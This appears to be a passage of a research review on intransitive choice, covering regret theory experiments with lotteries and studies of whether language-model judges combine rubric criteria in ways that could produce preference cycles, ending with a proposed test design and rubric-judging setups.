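Most people are transitive even on options that researchers designed to make them cycle. For Tversky's gambles, estimates of the share who cycle range from about 1% of people who saw the probabilities as numbers to about a quarter in the unscreened studies with many repetitions. The low estimates come from large samples with few repetitions, which can miss moderate tendencies to cycle, while the high ones come from small samples and depend on which models the researchers compared. For the lotteries based on Butler and Pogrebna's design, the best evidence about individuals is that 7 out of 22 people cycled. Cycles appear to be real for a minority of people, but the share found for one set of options can't be applied to another.

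The options that produce cycles are fairly close in overall value, and an option that is better on one criterion is worse on another. Many of the cycles disappear with modest changes in the options' spacing or prizes. Ordinary choices will seldom meet these conditions.

The evidence is weakest for options with several rated traits. The reanalyses and replications described here all used gambles, and Regenwetter and colleagues left the applicant study out of their reanalysis because three choices per pair were too few for their test. The best human evidence on rubric-like choices therefore still comes from 15 students whom Tversky selected because they seemed likely to cycle.

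## Regret theory and its tests

Most of the cycles that Butler and Pogrebna found ran in the direction that regret theory predicts. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed this theory in 1982, and David Bell independently published a similar one the same year. In both versions, people choosing under uncertainty care about both what they might get and what the rejected option would have given them. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), Bell suggests that money alone may not fully describe an outcome. People may feel regret when they learn that another choice would have paid more, and they may accept a lower expected return to avoid that feeling.

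### Comparing options state by state

Regret theory divides the future into states of the world, such as the possible results of a lottery draw. In state j, which has probability p_j, option x pays x_j and option y pays y_j. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, use a general form of the theory in which a person prefers x to y when

p_1Ψ(x_1, y_1) + p_2Ψ(x_2, y_2) + … + p_nΨ(x_n, y_n) > 0

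Ψ(x_j, y_j) is the net advantage of having chosen x if state j occurs. It has three properties:

- Skew-symmetry: Ψ(x, y) = −Ψ(y, x). Getting x and missing y is as good as getting y and missing x is bad. It follows that Ψ(x, x) = 0, so a state in which both options pay the same has no effect on the choice.
- Ψ(x, y) rises as x rises.
- Regret aversion: if x > y > z, then Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). One large gap counts more than two smaller gaps that add up to it.

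If the last condition were an equality, Ψ(x, y) would be a difference in utility, u(x) − u(y). Each option would then have a value of its own, as in expected utility theory, and cycles would be impossible. A more specific version of regret theory applies a convex function Q to this difference, so that Ψ(x, y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)). This is an additive difference rule with states in place of criteria, and it uses the same function for every state, weighted by the state's probability.

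Peter Fishburn published a related theory, SSB (skew-symmetric bilinear) utility, in 1982. It also compares outcomes with a skew-symmetric function, but it pairs every possible outcome of x with every possible outcome of y and weights each pair by the product of their probabilities. It therefore does not matter which outcomes occur in the same state. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, extended Fishburn's work and derived a form of regret theory from axioms like those behind expected utility theory. The main difference is that Sugden dropped transitivity.

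### Why the direction of a cycle matters

The answers A = (1, 2, 3), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (3, 1, 2) from the example of counting criteria can also serve as lotteries, with the three numbers as payoffs in three equally likely states. Suppose a person squares each difference in payoff and keeps its sign:

| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Sum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 | A |
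| B against C | −1 | +4 | −1 | +2 | B |
| C against A | +4 | −1 | −1 | +2 | C |

This person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The cycle would run the other way if they preferred whichever lottery in a pair pays more in most states. B pays slightly more than A in two states, but in the third it pays 1 while A pays 3, and that large gap outweighs the two small ones.

The squares are only one example of Ψ, but no other choice that satisfies the three conditions can produce the reverse cycle here. In each state, the three comparisons in the table together contribute

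Ψ(3, 1) − Ψ(3, 2) − Ψ(2, 1)

Regret aversion makes this positive, so the three sums can't all be negative, which the reverse cycle would require. Researchers can therefore use the direction of cycles on such options to tell whether people count advantages or give extra weight to large ones. The prediction holds only when the payoffs rotate in this way. For some other arrangements, regret theory allows cycles in either direction.

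All three lotteries offer the same chances of winning 1, 2 or 3, so Fishburn's theory and expected utility theory both imply indifference. In regret theory, the preferences come entirely from which payoffs occur together. If B and C exchange payoffs, so that B pays (3, 1, 2) and C pays (2, 3, 1), the cycle runs through the three names in the opposite order. Birnbaum and Diecidue (2015) call this kind of reversal "recycling".

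### The 1991 experiment

Loomes and colleagues had 200 people choose between lotteries that paid according to a numbered ticket. Each person held a sealed envelope with a ticket from 1 to 100, and at the end a die roll determined which of their 20 choices would count for real money. One set of three lotteries was:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
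| Long shot | £18 | £0 | £0 | £5.40 |
| Middle bet | £8 | £8 | £0 | £4.80 |
| Sure thing | £4 | £4 | £4 | £4.00 |

Regret theory allows someone to prefer the middle bet to the long shot, the sure thing to the middle bet, and the long shot to the sure thing. On tickets 1–30, the long shot pays £10 more than the middle bet and £14 more than the sure thing, and the larger gap gets disproportionate weight.

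This cycle would explain a puzzle called preference reversal, in which people put a higher price on a long shot but choose the safer bet when offered both. Someone with this cycle values the long shot at more than £4 and the middle bet at less than £4, yet chooses the middle bet over the long shot. Other researchers had blamed the methods experimenters used to get people to state prices. Loomes and colleagues avoided that problem by asking only for choices.

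Each person faced five sets of three lotteries. Across all ten sets in the experiment, 16.9% of the choice patterns were cycles in the predicted direction and 3.5% were cycles in the opposite direction. The predicted cycle was more common than the opposite cycle in every set, and the difference was significant in seven. Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction and 19 only in the opposite direction.

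Random errors need not produce both cycles equally often, although Loomes and colleagues argued that they should. In the set shown above, the most common pattern was to rank the sure thing first, the middle bet second and the long shot last. Someone with that ranking would show the predicted cycle by making one error, choosing the long shot over the sure thing, but would have to make two errors to show the opposite cycle.

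Equal error rates still can't explain the result. A transitive person who errs with probability e on every choice shows a cycle with probability e(1 − e). The total of 20.4% would imply an error rate of about 29%. At that rate, one cycle could be at most 2.5 times as common as the other, but the predicted cycle was almost five times as common.

But unequal error rates could explain this result. If everyone had the most common ranking and made errors only when choosing between the long shot and the sure thing, every cycle would run in the predicted direction. Birnbaum credits Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) with pointing out that unequal errors can make transitive people look intransitive in tests like this. Loomes and colleagues asked each question only once, so they couldn't estimate the error rate for each choice.

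### Splitting an event in two

The way the lotteries were displayed could also have caused the cycles. When people compared the middle bet with the long shot, the middle bet's £8 prize filled two boxes, one for tickets 1–30 and one for tickets 31–60. When they compared it with the sure thing, the prize filled a single box for tickets 1–60. If two 30% chances of £8 seem better than one 60% chance, the middle bet looks better against the long shot than against the sure thing. That encourages two of the three choices in the predicted cycle, even without regret.

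In an event-splitting effect, the weight people give to an outcome depends on how many states it occurs in as well as on its total probability. In *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) examined earlier experiments in which people's choices seemed to depend on how payoffs lined up across states. They found that event-splitting was largely responsible for those results.

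Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, then tested whether event-splitting also caused the cycles. They redrew the displays so that each prize filled the same number of boxes in every comparison. With the original display of the £18, £8 and £4 lotteries, 12.2% of people showed the predicted cycle and 2.2% the opposite one. With the redrawn display, the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%, so event-splitting didn't seem to be the cause.

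Cycles were more common, and a larger share of them ran in the same direction, when a table lined up the two lotteries' payoffs state by state than when each lottery was described separately. This fits regret theory, because a table makes it easier to see what the other lottery would have paid. But it also means the cycles depend partly on how the lotteries are presented, so they aren't a fixed feature of people's preferences.

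Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, was not convinced that Starmer and Sugden had ruled out event-splitting. Different groups of people had seen the two displays, and the groups chose differently even on a question that was identical in both. The group with the redrawn display may have been more averse to risk, which could have hidden an effect of the new layout. Humphrey therefore gave 80 people every version of the questions. The table shows the share who cycled in the predicted direction, followed by the share who cycled in the opposite direction:

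| Prizes | Middle prize split in one comparison only | Split in both comparisons | Split in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18, £8, £4 | 13.8% / 2.5% | 16.3% / 0% | 8.8% / 1.3% |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 17.5% / 0% | 10.0% / 0% | 11.3% / 0% |
| £32, £15, £12.50 | 17.5% / 2.5% | 7.5% / 0% | 10.0% / 2.5% |

If event-splitting caused the cycles, they should have appeared only in the first column, where the middle prize filled two boxes in one comparison and one in the other. They were rarer in the other columns for two of the three sets of prizes, but they didn't disappear. The predicted cycle was significantly more common than the opposite one in eight of the nine cases. Raising the prizes by 75% made little difference. Humphrey concluded that a combination of regret theory and presentation effects best explained the results.

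Errors remain a possible explanation here too. In all nine cases, a single error would turn the most common patterns of choice into the predicted cycle.

### Lotteries tailored to each person

These experiments gave everyone the same lotteries, but lotteries that make one person cycle may not make another do so. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, instead measured each person's Ψ and designed lotteries that should make that person cycle. They tested 54 students in Rotterdam and excluded four whose answers suggested confusion.

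The first stage found payoffs separated by equal steps. For each student, the researchers found an amount x₁ that made these two lotteries equally attractive:

- a one-third chance of x₁, otherwise €11
- a one-third chance of €20, otherwise €16

The lead of x₁ over €20 then exactly offsets the lead of €16 over €11. The experimenters replaced €20 with x₁ and asked again to find x₂, and so on up to x₅. Each step from one amount to the next offsets the same lead of €16 over €11, so all the steps count equally for that student. The amounts rose from €20 to an average of about €90 for x₅.

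The second stage measured how much weight larger leads carried. Based on the average answers, a lead of slightly less than two steps counted as much as three single steps, so large leads counted more than in proportion to their size, as regret theory requires. This was true of 35 of the 50 students individually.

The final stage used 14 sets of three lotteries. One set had these payoffs in three equally likely states:

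| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

A is two steps ahead of B in the first state and one step behind in each of the others. B has the same kind of advantage over C, and C over A, so these lotteries reproduce the 1, 2, 3 example in units fitted to each student. Anyone for whom a two-step lead outweighs two one-step leads should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

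Few of the students' choice patterns were cycles. Across the 14 sets, an average of 4.0% were cycles in the predicted direction and 6.4% in the opposite direction. When Baillon and colleagues simulated people who followed regret theory but made errors, at least 25% of the patterns were cycles, and about 50% were under the more realistic assumptions. In nearly all the simulations, the predicted cycle was much more common than the opposite one.

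Errors could account for the few cycles observed. Students changed about 27% of their answers when a question from this stage came up again. If a person with transitive preferences is equally likely to err on every choice, the chance of a cycle is half the chance of changing an answer. Cycles would then occur about 13.5% of the time, more than the 10.4% observed.

According to Baillon and colleagues' 2013 working paper, ten students had a Ψ that differed significantly from a straight line. Among these, the students who gave more extra weight to large leads had more cycles in the predicted direction, but none of the ten had more than three cycles in 14 sets. The working paper also compares regret theory with prospect theory, which values each option separately and weights its outcomes partly by their rank. Prospect theory predicted 55.9% of the choices correctly, compared with 49.6% for a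 general model that includes regret theory and 50% expected from random guessing.

This is stronger evidence than the 1991 results, because the design accounted for differences between people and the two cycles were about equally easy to produce by error. On these lotteries, 42% of choice patterns were one error away from the predicted cycle and 48% were one error away from the opposite one, compared with 58% and 22% in the 1991 experiment. Part of the earlier imbalance may therefore have arisen because some rankings were more popular than others. A weakness of the tailored test is that errors in its first stage carry over into the lotteries, but the simulations included such errors and still produced far more cycles.

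### Cycles that remain after allowing for errors

The best evidence for cycles in the regret direction comes from Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries. Birnbaum reanalyzed the data, allowing a different error rate for each choice, and estimated that an average of 18% of students truly had this cycle across the 11 sets. Earlier studies of similar choices that also allowed for errors found lower rates. Birnbaum and Diecidue, for example, found very few people with cycles in either direction.

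Whether regret theory explains the students' cycles depends on how they compared the prizes. Birnbaum tried a flexible additive difference model, which can represent regret theory, on the set with the most cycles. The model could produce the students' cycle if they compared prizes listed in the same position, such as £15 in one lottery with £27 in another, but not if they considered every possible combination of prizes. So the students may have treated positions in the display as states of the world.

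The position-based model is also hard to refute with such data, because it allows six of the eight possible patterns of choice. Birnbaum prefers to test another of its predictions, restricted branch independence, which resembles interactive independence but applies to states. If two lotteries share a payoff in some state, changing that payoff shouldn't affect the choice between them. Birnbaum and Diecidue found systematic violations of this property, which count against regret theory and other additive difference models of gambling whether or not people's preferences cycle.

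### Can such cycles be rational?

Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that feeling regret is neither rational nor irrational, and that people who expect to feel it can reasonably take it into account. Choosing A over B may lead to different regrets from choosing A over C, even though the person ends up with A both times. Transitivity does not account for this difference, so they considered it too strict a requirement for rational choice.

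The main objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone who owns A prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. A trader offers them C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. Each trade seems worth a penny to them, but after all three they own A again and are three pence poorer. The trader can repeat this until they run out of money.

Defenders of regret theory reply, in Humphrey's account, that intransitive preferences are necessary but not sufficient for a money pump, because people can recognise what the trader is doing and refuse. Loomes and Sugden (1987) give a more formal answer in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*. They extend the theory to choices among more than two options and show that a person who follows the extended version neither cycles forever nor trades their way into bankruptcy. Preferences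 between two options can depend on what else is available, so a person who knows that A, B and C are all on offer needn't follow the preferences they would have if only two were.

This reply works for someone who foresees the whole sequence of offers, but less well for someone who treats each offer as the only one they will get. Avoiding bankruptcy also doesn't prove that the preferences are reasonable, since a person might avoid the money pump by refusing to trade.

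Another defence is to count getting £1 after turning down £3 as a different outcome from getting £1 after turning down £2. The three comparisons then no longer share the same options, so the choices don't violate transitivity. But if any difference between the rejected options can create a new outcome, no set of choices could violate transitivity. The defence therefore needs an independent reason to think the difference matters. For people, the feeling of regret may be such a reason.

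### Replacing states with criteria

The formula also works for an AI judge if criteria replace states and their weights replace probabilities. A judge that gives disproportionate weight to large leads would then have the cycle that regret theory predicts on the rotating scores in the example.

A judge could show such a cycle without feeling regret. In 2010 Loomes proposed the perceived relative argument model, in which the larger of two opposing advantages gets disproportionate attention. The model doesn't involve regret, yet it predicts the same cycle as regret theory on several of Baillon and colleagues' sets of lotteries. An AI judge might likewise give extra weight to a large lead because a serious factual error stands out more than several small flaws.

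Loomes and Sugden's defence of cycles doesn't apply to the judge, because the judge has no uncertain outcome to regret. A lottery pays in only one state, and people may later learn that the rejected option would have paid more. But an answer has all its scores at once, so no later event makes one criterion count and the others irrelevant. Loomes and Sugden's reply to the money pump doesn't help much either, because an automated system like the one in the *TAME* example may never consider all the versions together.

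Measurement is also harder with criteria than with lotteries. A lottery's payoffs are all in money, and the experimenter sets the probabilities, but criteria may lack a common scale, and a judge may apply weights that nobody gave it. If accuracy matters more to the judge than the other criteria, a large lead in accuracy may decide a comparison even though the judge gives no extra weight to large leads in general. A fair test would therefore rotate the scores across the criteria, so that each criterion provides the large lead in one of the three comparisons, as in the example.

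## Whether AI judges compare criterion by criterion

No published study appears to have fitted a lexicographic semiorder or a regret model to an AI judge's verdicts on answers. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from studies of other questions, such as how language models choose between gambles.

### Tversky's gambles

Song and colleagues gave gambles like Tversky's to ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are now more than two years old. They used five sets of five gambles and wrote the prizes and probabilities in six formats. In each format, each model compared every pair in a set 20 times, ten times in each order, for a total of 60,000 choices.

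For each combination of language model, set and format, Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities, and the other compared a mixture of orderings with that same statistical model. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, 10 against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. None came from the base models, which had learned only to continue text.

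A model could pass this test without considering the gambles. Song and colleagues added together the choices from both orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble, or picked at random, would seem to choose each gamble about half the time. Choice rates of one half fit a mixture of rankings well. The base models' results consistently favoured the mixture, but this may reflect position bias or random choice instead of stable values.

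The test was also unlikely to produce cycles. Tversky had to screen students to find some who cycled, and people seldom cycle when they read the probabilities as numbers, as the models did. In one of the five sets, as Song and colleagues list it, two gambles have both a smaller prize and a lower chance of winning than a third, so choosing between either of them and the third involves no trade-off. Some base models produced unusable text when not limited to a single token (a word or part of a word), so the models had to answer with one token and could not write out any reasoning before choosing.

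Newer models that reason before answering seem even less likely to cycle on gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with the agent's, and the order of the gambles barely affected them. Each gamble has a single expected payoff, so a model that followed it exactly could not cycle. The leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and order affected them strongly. But the experiment used only three separate pairs of gambles, so it could not reveal a cycle in either group.

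Other studies disagree about which theory of human choice fits best. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that versions of prospect theory fitted best for eight of nine models. Prospect theory values each gamble separately, so this result also counts against criterion-by-criterion comparison. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory captured the choices of Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. However, it tested prospect theory with only one set of parameters, and others might have fitted better.

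Even consistent results on gambles would be weak evidence of how a model compares answers. A model can calculate a gamble's average payoff, but no such formula exists for a cover letter. The same model might therefore give each gamble an overall value and still compare letters one criterion at a time.

### Counting criteria against instructions

An experiment in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judging with a rubric. Its benchmark, TradeoffBench, has five pass/fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the main experiment, the judge received only the result of the comparison on each criterion (response A ahead, response B ahead or a tie), not the responses themselves.

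Under the instructions, the judge could pick a winner only if one response was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each response was ahead on something, the judge had to answer "underdetermined". The prompt forbade weighting the criteria, prioritizing some over others, or taking a majority vote across them.

Six open-weight models took this test without reasoning first. All six gave the right answer on every one of the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and the 289 pairs with identical results. But on the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time. Pan and colleagues then swapped the responses to see which choices depended on order:

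| Model | Conflicts where it picked a winner | Same response in both orders | First-listed response in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 176 | 766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 72 | 78 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 165 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 62 | 11 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 102 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers covers only the original order. Most of GLM-4-9B's violations came from position bias. Mistral-Small-24B picked a winner only when the response ahead on more criteria was also listed first, so none of its choices held when the order was swapped. Across the six models, 577 choices held in both orders, all for the response ahead on more criteria. No choice held in both orders when each response was ahead on the same number of criteria.

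The 577 choices are only about 7% of the 8,070 combinations of model and conflict, and many of them concern the same pairs. Rules other than counting can also fit the choices. Pan and colleagues tried two priority rules, one that goes through the list of criteria from the top and one that goes from the bottom. Each chooses by the first criterion on which the responses differ. The rule that starts from the bottom matched every surviving choice by Qwen3-8B, OLMo-Hybrid-7B and EXAONE-4.0-32B. Neither rule matched all the choices by Phi-4-14B or GLM-4-9B, but those two models might have followed another order of priority.

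The larger limitation is that the judge was given only criterion-by-criterion comparisons of the responses. The experiment therefore tests how models combine such comparisons, not whether they make them when they read two full answers. It also doesn't show that judges' preferences cycle, because counting how many criteria favor each response can't produce a cycle when the criteria are pass/fail. It does show that some models tend to count criteria even when told not to, which could cause cycles on criteria with three or more grades.

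### Verdicts on full responses

Pan and colleagues also had the six models read the full responses and say which was better overall, without forbidding them to weigh criteria. The models picked a winner in 97% to 100% of 895 conflicts. No single set of criterion weights could explain all the choices of any one model. To make one set fit, the researchers had to discard at least 12.6% to 32.0% of the choices, depending on the model.

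On pass/fail criteria, a more complicated rule can add little to a set of weights. Counting, a strict order of priority and every additive difference rule all amount to some set of weights, so none of them, applied consistently to the criteria as scored, could produce those discarded choices.

Position bias is a more likely cause. Swapping the order of the responses changed between 22% and 65% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the same prompt was repeated. Phi-4-14B had the highest figure on both measures. The experiment without full responses also suggests position bias, because the number of choices Pan and colleagues had to discard equaled the number of pairs for which the model picked the first-listed response in both orders. Models that read full text can also misjudge whether a response meets a criterion, which would add exceptions.

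### What reasoning changes

With reasoning on, models almost stopped breaking the ban on counting criteria. Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible combination of results on the five criteria, in both orders and in three notations, and repeated each prompt with three random seeds. The models picked a forbidden winner in only 2 of the 9,720 judgments where criteria conflicted. In one of those two, EXAONE-4.0-32B stated that the criteria conflicted four to one but still chose the option favored by the majority.

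With reasoning off, the notation made a large difference. Qwen3-8B picked forbidden winners in 79% of judgments when the results were in words, 28% when in signed numbers and 8% when in a table. A stable preference for counting should not depend so much on notation, so the way the prompt presents the results probably had a large effect on these verdicts.

The near-perfect score with reasoning on shows that these models can obey a ban on counting, but not how they combine criteria when they are free to choose. Pan and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger reasoning model, which read the full responses to 200 conflicts in both orders. Under the strict rule, it never picked a winner. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it picked one in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it used. A strong reasoning judge therefore often settles conflicts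 between criteria without saying how, and it might be counting criteria, weighting them or doing something else.

### Predicting a verdict from its parts

The nearest thing to a fitted rule for combining criteria comes from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy. The judges considered one attribute at a time, in both orders. For each judge, Cao and colleagues then fitted the formula

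P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Here d_k records which response the judge found to have more of attribute k, w_k is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. The formula predicted about 82% of the judges' overall verdicts. When the researchers fitted it to different parts of the data, each judge's weights were nearly the same each time.

An attribute comparison records which response has more of something, but not how much more, so the formula is a weighted count. A judge that followed such a rule could cycle, but the formula's good predictions don't show that judges follow it. The formula would also predict the verdicts of a judge that gave every response a fixed overall value, because that judge would usually prefer the response ahead on the most important attributes. Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation.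 Their data also can't show whether judges cycle, because each question has only two responses and a cycle needs at least three.

*TrustJudge* offers another hint. Its judges sometimes preferred the response they had given a lower score when scoring each response separately. A judge that simply compared two stable overall values would not do this. But whole-number scores are coarse, and random variation in the scores or the comparison could produce the same contradiction.

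Xu and colleagues did not test their conjecture that hidden criteria cause some cycles, but they found that giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced violations of transitivity. The reduction may have come from replacing the hidden criteria with explicit ones, or from making verdicts less noisy.

### Several rankings in one model

A model's choices can also be inconsistent because it draws on several rankings. Chawla and colleagues tested this idea on seven models, with 50 items in each of four tasks. They first checked whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the choices. Suppose each item has a fixed value, and every comparison adds independent noise from the same distribution to both values. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. This condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is stricter than weak stochastic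 transitivity, and choices can violate it without forming a cycle.

In nearly all cases, the models violated the condition by more than such noise could explain. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and presentation order separately. Some violations were true cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

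That result rules out only one simple kind of noise. A model with a single fixed ranking can still violate the condition if it errs more often on some comparisons than on others, as in Birnbaum's example.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices, each ranking with its own rate of random answers. To see whether the extra rankings helped, they held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives.

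The factual tasks matter most for the question of criteria because a city's population is one number, with nothing to trade off. Yet four of the seven models seemed to need two to five rankings for it. Some of the inconsistency came from particular cities. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, came third in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B and 41st in its main ranking. Among triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion".

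Confusion about a few cities is a simpler explanation for these inconsistencies, though a model might still compare cities by several cues, such as how famous they are or which state they are in. Such inconsistencies are therefore not by themselves a sign that a model compares criterion by criterion, even on a task like ranking jokes, where several criteria might apply. The mixture also improved predictions little or not at all on city populations, so the evidence for several rankings there is weaker than the number of fitted rankings suggests.

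### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) got a different result for mixtures when they tested moral judgments in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, which makes 21 pairs. Each model compared every pair at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of choices.

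The models answered "1" or "2" without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues didn't sample these answers repeatedly. They read off the probability that the model gave to each number, which avoids the sampling error that troubles experiments on people. They then checked each set against three conditions, and repeated the checks after averaging each model's 12 sets:

| Condition | Separate sets that met it | Models that met it after averaging |
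|---|---|---|
| The likelier choices fit one ranking | 36 of 60 | 4 of 5 |
| Every choice fits one ranking with probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 | 0 of 5 |
| The probabilities fit a mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

In 60% of sets, the more likely choices in all 21 comparisons fit a single ranking. Coin flips would do so only about 0.24% of the time. This is a demanding standard, because one cycle among the 35 triples in a set is enough to fail it.

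Only 22% of the sets that Wasson and colleagues collected fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chawla and colleagues, whose model adds random errors to each ranking but always produces choice probabilities that fit such a mixture. Their model therefore could not have reproduced most of the sets.

Averaging may explain much of the difference. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to pooled choices from both presentation orders and four wordings, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and levels of severity, four of the five models passed. Some of the rankings that seem to coexist within a model may therefore be its responses to different versions of the prompt. The tasks and models also differed, so averaging is only a partial explanation.

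For the moral judgments, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm first among the seven wrongs in one order and sixth in the other. Since each set used a single order, position bias could have caused many of the failures to form a ranking. Nobody scored the acts on separate criteria, so the results can't show whether the models compared them criterion by criterion.

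### A decisive test

To find out whether a judge compares criterion by criterion, researchers would need answers with known scores on each criterion, chosen so that different rules predict different cycles. Two sets of three answers used earlier would do this:

| Rule | Accuracy and clarity: A (6, 9), B (7, 7), C (8, 5) | Three criteria: A (1, 2, 3), B (2, 3, 1), C (3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted total | No cycle | No cycle |
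| Counting criteria won | Three ties | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Lexicographic semiorder that ignores 1-point differences | A over B, B over C, C over A | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Extra weight on large leads, as in regret theory, with all criteria equally important | A over B, B over C, A over C | A over B, B over C, C over A |

A researcher needs both sets to tell the rules apart. On the three-criterion set, the lexicographic semiorder and the regret-like rule predict the same cycle, because both favour the answer with the 2-point lead. Their predictions differ on the two-criterion set. Each rule predicts a different pattern across the two sets, and the researcher can publish these predictions before running the judge.

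Suitable answers are not hard to make, because TradeoffBench already uses one program to write responses that match a chosen set of results and another to check them. A graded version could measure completeness by the number of required facts and concision by the number of words. The original pass/fail version would serve as a control. The rules in the table cannot produce cycles with pass/fail results, so any cycles in the control would come from something else, such as noise or position bias.

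Researchers would also have to fit the scores to the judge. They could first estimate its threshold for accuracy and then choose scores to match, as Tversky did with the college applicants. The estimate and the test would use different answers. For the three-criterion set, they would need to measure how many points on one criterion the judge treats as equal to a point on another, as Baillon and colleagues did with money. They could then move each pattern of scores to different criteria to see whether a cycle depends on one criterion mattering more than the rest.

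Researchers should show the judge every pair in both orders and analyse the two orders separately before combining them. A cycle caused purely by position bias will reverse when the answers swap places, while one caused by the criteria should keep its direction.

Researchers also need enough runs to show that the three win rates around the cycle add up to clearly more than 2, which is necessary to rule out a mixture of orderings. If each rate is 80%, the total is 2.4. With 40 runs per pair, the standard error of this total is about 0.11, so the excess over 2 is unlikely to be chance. With ten runs per pair, the standard error is about 0.22, and the excess could easily be chance. Researchers could read the probabilities directly from models that answer immediately, as Wasson and colleagues did, but they would have to sample answers from reasoning models.

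Even a stable cycle could come from a quirk in one text, so the test also needs many sets of texts with the same scores. With 50 versions of each set and 40 runs per pair, it would take 12,000 calls, far fewer than the 182.7 million that Cao and colleagues used for their attribute comparisons.

Researchers would also have to check that the judge scores each criterion as they intended. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol apply the strict rule to 23 pairs of real responses on which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. It still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, each time because it found no conflict between the criteria. Asking the judge about each criterion separately would identify such cases. In a separate part of the experiment, giving it the scores without the texts would test how it combines criteria, independently of how it assesses the texts.

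If a judge produced the cycles that a lexicographic semiorder predicts, researchers could help confirm the rule with a test like Birnbaum's for gambles. They would take a pair in which accuracy decides the choice and keep making the less accurate answer clearer. This should never change the verdict under a lexicographic semiorder, but it could under a rule that adds up differences. A judge that produced no cycles on any of these sets might still compare criterion by criterion, but its rule would have to be close to a weighted total over the scores tested.

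## Judging each rubric item separately

If a judge's preferences cycle because of how it combines criteria, a developer can have it compare answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and use a formula to combine the results into an overall verdict. This removes any cycles caused by how the judge combines criteria. Cycles within a single criterion can remain, and the formula can create new ones.

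### Three ways to use a rubric

| Design | What the prompt contains | What the judge returns | Who combines the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | The whole rubric | One verdict | The judge |
| Joint item verdicts | The whole rubric | One verdict per item | The developer |
| Separate calls | One item | One verdict | The developer |

Each design works for comparing two answers or for judging one answer at a time.

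Judging a ten-item rubric with separate calls takes ten calls, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the cost rises far less than tenfold. They made separate calls their main method to avoid halo effects, in which a grader's impression of one quality influences the marks for others. For example, an essay's elegant style might raise its mark for accuracy. Their main conclusions did not change when the same judges gave the item verdicts jointly. But those conclusions concerned whether cheaper classifiers could replace language models as judges, and the tests measured agreement with human labels, so they provide no evidence about cycles.

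### A checklist with one overall verdict

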